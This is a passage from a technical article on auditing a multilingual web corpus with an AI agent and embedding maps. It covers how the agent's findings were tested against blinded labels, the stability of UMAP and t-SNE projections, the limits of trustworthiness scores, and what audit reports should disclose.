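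Documents on those hosts make up exactly 5.32% of the corpus, but the share that is defective is uncertain. If 74% of the farm's documents are defective, they make up about 3.9% of the corpus, with an interval of 2.7% to 4.7%.

One finding failed the test. The agent had reported a network of apparently hijacked websites that published the same medical articles in machine-translated Slovak. The web addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters, which seemed like good evidence, but the reader judged only one of 14 documents defective, about the same rate as in the control.

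The agent may still have been right about where the articles came from. The guidelines allowed decent translations, and the agent had described the text as fluent. The reader had also labelled 12 of the 14 documents before the team clarified that fluent pages count as junk if they exist only to place links or keywords. But the labels don't support the claim that these documents are unusable, which is what matters for deleting them. The network holds 3.22% of the words in the corpus, so a developer who trusted the agent's description would have deleted a lot of text that the reader mostly considered acceptable.

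**Comparison with fixed samples.** Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule. The model had no tools and saw only the metadata and first 400 characters of each document. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the documents: at random, by lowest language score, by disagreement between language detectors, and by highest number of near-copies.

The low-score sample led to four selectors that passed the labelling test, at a cost of $1.03. The agent's three runs led to two, three and three passing selectors. The difference is small, because one of the sample's four selectors passed with only four defects in seven labelled documents. The agent also read fewer than 200 documents per run. Still, this is no evidence that an agent finds more faults than a well-chosen sample. The agent's advantage was that it also measured how common each fault was and investigated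 why the filters had missed it.

The seven selectors took 0.7 seconds in total to run on the full corpus because they used only existing metadata, such as web hosts, language predictions and profanity counts. Having the same model classify every document would have cost between $12,000 and $90,000. The selectors also ran on 28,720 documents that the agent had never had access to, and the share each one matched was between 0.86 and 1.06 times its original share. This is good evidence that the rules were not fitted to a few documents the agent had seen.

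The team did not measure recall, so nobody knows how much Czech text or spam the selectors missed. A further run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, found the same content farm and proposed four new problems, one affecting 903,273 documents. Nobody has labelled documents from these four, but they suggest that the list of seven findings may be incomplete.

The audit shows that the procedure works, but no selector used embeddings, so it doesn't show that maps are a good source of hypotheses. A map might even have hidden the content farm by scattering its pages among several subjects. A selector based on embeddings would be much slower unless the developer had already embedded the whole corpus.

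### Checking whether a pattern is stable

Before writing a selector, an auditor can remake the map with something changed and see whether the pattern reappears. Each change can expose a different kind of error.

| What changes | Error it can expose | Error it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | An accidental arrangement of dots | A false pattern that the method produces every time |
| Projection settings | A clump that depends on the number of neighbours | A fault in the embeddings |
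| Embedding model | A peculiarity of one model | A weakness that both models share |
| Sample of documents | A clump that depends on a few documents | A bias in how both samples were drawn |

Remaking a map with a new random seed is the easiest check and the weakest. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs for each. The software rotated, flipped and rescaled the maps to match each other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences, which varied greatly between datasets. For one set of points arranged in circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. For a shapeless cloud of random points, 1,000 runs gave almost the same picture, with the same false areas of high and low density. An auditor who got the same map from ten seeds could easily mistake the dense areas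 for real clusters.

Changing the data slightly is a better test. Adding 1% to 5% random noise before each run reduced these false patterns on average, with little effect on map quality. Another option is to leave out some documents, which doesn't alter the embeddings. The software can then plot each point at its median position across all the runs and colour it by how far it moves. However, heavy noise and small subsamples made the maps worse at showing near neighbours, which are the most reliable part of a map.

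It's better to calculate whether a cluster has returned than to compare two maps by eye. When both maps show the same documents, a simple measure is

overlap = documents in both clusters ÷ documents in either cluster

Suppose the original cluster has 500 documents, its closest match on the new map has 450, and they share 400. The two clusters contain 550 distinct documents, so the overlap is 400 ÷ 550 = 0.73. If the new map uses a new sample, the two maps have few documents in common. The auditor can instead run the selector on both samples and compare the share of documents it matches in each.

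A stable cluster can still have the wrong label. If a cluster appears on only one map in ten but its selector picks out broken pages 90% of the time, it has still led to a true finding. Stability matters more when the claim is about the groups themselves, such as that a corpus contains two distinct kinds of medical text.

### Scores for the quality of a projection

Two common scores measure how well a map preserves each document's nearest neighbours. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives the formulas. For n documents and neighbourhoods of size k,

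trustworthiness = 1 − [2 ÷ (n × k × (2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The sum covers every false neighbour, meaning a document j that is among the k nearest to i on the map but not among the k nearest in the full embeddings. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the closest document to i in the embeddings, 2 if it is the next closest, and so on. A false neighbour therefore lowers the score more the higher its rank.

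Continuity applies the same formula to documents that are among the k nearest in the embeddings but not on the map, using their ranks on the map. Low trustworthiness means the map puts unrelated documents together, and low continuity means it separates related ones.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a high score is weaker evidence of an accurate map than it appears, for example on a map of 1,000 documents with k = 10.

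| What the map does to each document | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| Five of its ten neighbours are false, each with a rank of 20 | 0.995 |
| One of its ten neighbours is false, with a rank of 500 | 0.95 |
| All of its neighbours are random | about 0.50 |

A map can therefore score 0.95 with one unrelated document in every neighbourhood, and a random arrangement scores about 0.5. *Necessary but not Sufficient* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2025) reports a trustworthiness of 0.951 for a t-SNE map of handwritten digits, although only 44% of the neighbours were true ones.

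The choice of neighbourhood size, k, also matters. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) argues that small neighbourhoods are the most important to get right, because people interpret dots that are close together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (2020) calculates the scores for 20 neighbourhood sizes, from 1% to 20% of the points, to avoid relying on one value.

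A good score does not prove that a map reflects the data. Machado and colleagues trained neural networks to produce meaningless maps with high scores. On one dataset of human movements, the points collapsed towards a corner of the map, yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02. On the handwritten digits, a fake map scored 0.910, while the genuine map it was based on, made with the Isomap method, scored 0.763. After further processing, some fakes showed rings or dumbbells that did not exist in the data.

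The team concludes that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score is not enough to accept one. It recommends using eight different measures together, although no single measure reliably exposed the fake maps. Those maps were built to deceive, and the team thinks an ordinary projection is unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

First, the scores are averages. If a map of 100,000 documents completely misplaces 60 dangerous ones, its trustworthiness will usually fall by only about 0.001. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) makes the general point that one number can't show where a projection is bad, and presents a tool that displays quality for separate regions. An auditor can likewise calculate the score for the suspicious cluster alone.

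Second, trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the distances, not their size. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order unchanged, so a map that greatly exaggerates its clusters can get the same score as one that shows them fairly.

Third, the scores measure how well the map matches the embeddings, not the text. If the embedding model puts a call to arson next to an objection to it, a map with perfect scores will too.

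### How people use and misuse maps

Whether a map helps an audit also depends on the person reading it. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study by Xia and colleagues in which t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for identifying clusters but were less effective for comparing their density or the distances between them. Jeon's team also lists finding outliers as a suitable task. This seems too generous for an audit, since both methods can hide a document that is far from all the others.

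Jeon and colleagues then reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and interviewed 12 researchers who use projections. They found that people often use t-SNE and UMAP for tasks they are not suited to. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for choosing their projection method. Several researchers regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", meaning reviewers would not question them. Interviews with eight specialists suggested that published warnings had done little to reduce this misuse.

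Rieck is more optimistic in *Underestimating Users*. Rieck used to worry about misleading colour scales in scientific pictures, but learned from talking to users that they used the pictures to form hypotheses, which they then tested. Rieck sees people using UMAP and t-SNE in a similar way. This is one researcher's impression, but it shows that a distorted picture doesn't have to lead to a false conclusion.

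The best evidence that maps help with training data comes from two of the ten people who tried the tool Texture. One opened some outlying clusters on a map of 15,000 Reddit posts and found that they all contained copies of a single post, which made up almost a third of the data. Another found that about 30% of a fine-tuning dataset was prompts with the same beginning and slightly different endings. The second participant said the tool made it easy to look at data.

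Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that every participant analysed the same data twice, first with their usual methods and then with Texture, so some discoveries may have come from the extra time. The study also had no comparison group. Even so, these two finds are reliable because repeated text is easy to verify. The participant with the Reddit posts went back to the code, removed the copies and continued with the remaining 10,000 posts. A claim such as "this region is mostly hostile" would have needed blinded labels.

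### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can't judge a finding from a picture of the map and a cluster title. They need enough information to repeat the test and to see where it could have gone wrong:

- the version of the corpus, the size of the sample on the map and how the auditor drew it
- the embedding model, its length limit, and how the software handled longer documents
- the projection and clustering methods, with their settings and seeds, and the results of any stability checks
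- the exact selector and the number of documents it matches in the whole corpus
- the labelling guidelines, the number of readers and documents, the results for the control, and the margins of error
- an estimate of recall, or a statement that nobody measured it
- how many patterns the auditor examined, including those that failed

The last item is easy to leave out, but it matters. One confirmed pattern out of two is much stronger evidence than one out of 200, because with 200 attempts some will pass by luck. Šuppa and colleagues published the finding that failed, along with the labels, the agent's instructions and a log of every step the agent took. When they repeated 147 of the logged searches and counts, 144 returned the same results.

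They also disclosed a correction that made their own method look worse. Their software had lost seven labels, and restoring them moved the best fixed sample from a tie with the agent to first place. Readers needed the labels and the rule for passing to see how close the two results were.

A report should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that could not run. The original FineWeb2 release lacks some of the metadata in the version that the team audited, so five of the seven selectors don't work on it. The team's software marked those five tests as unmeasurable instead of reporting zero matches, which would have made the corpus look clean.
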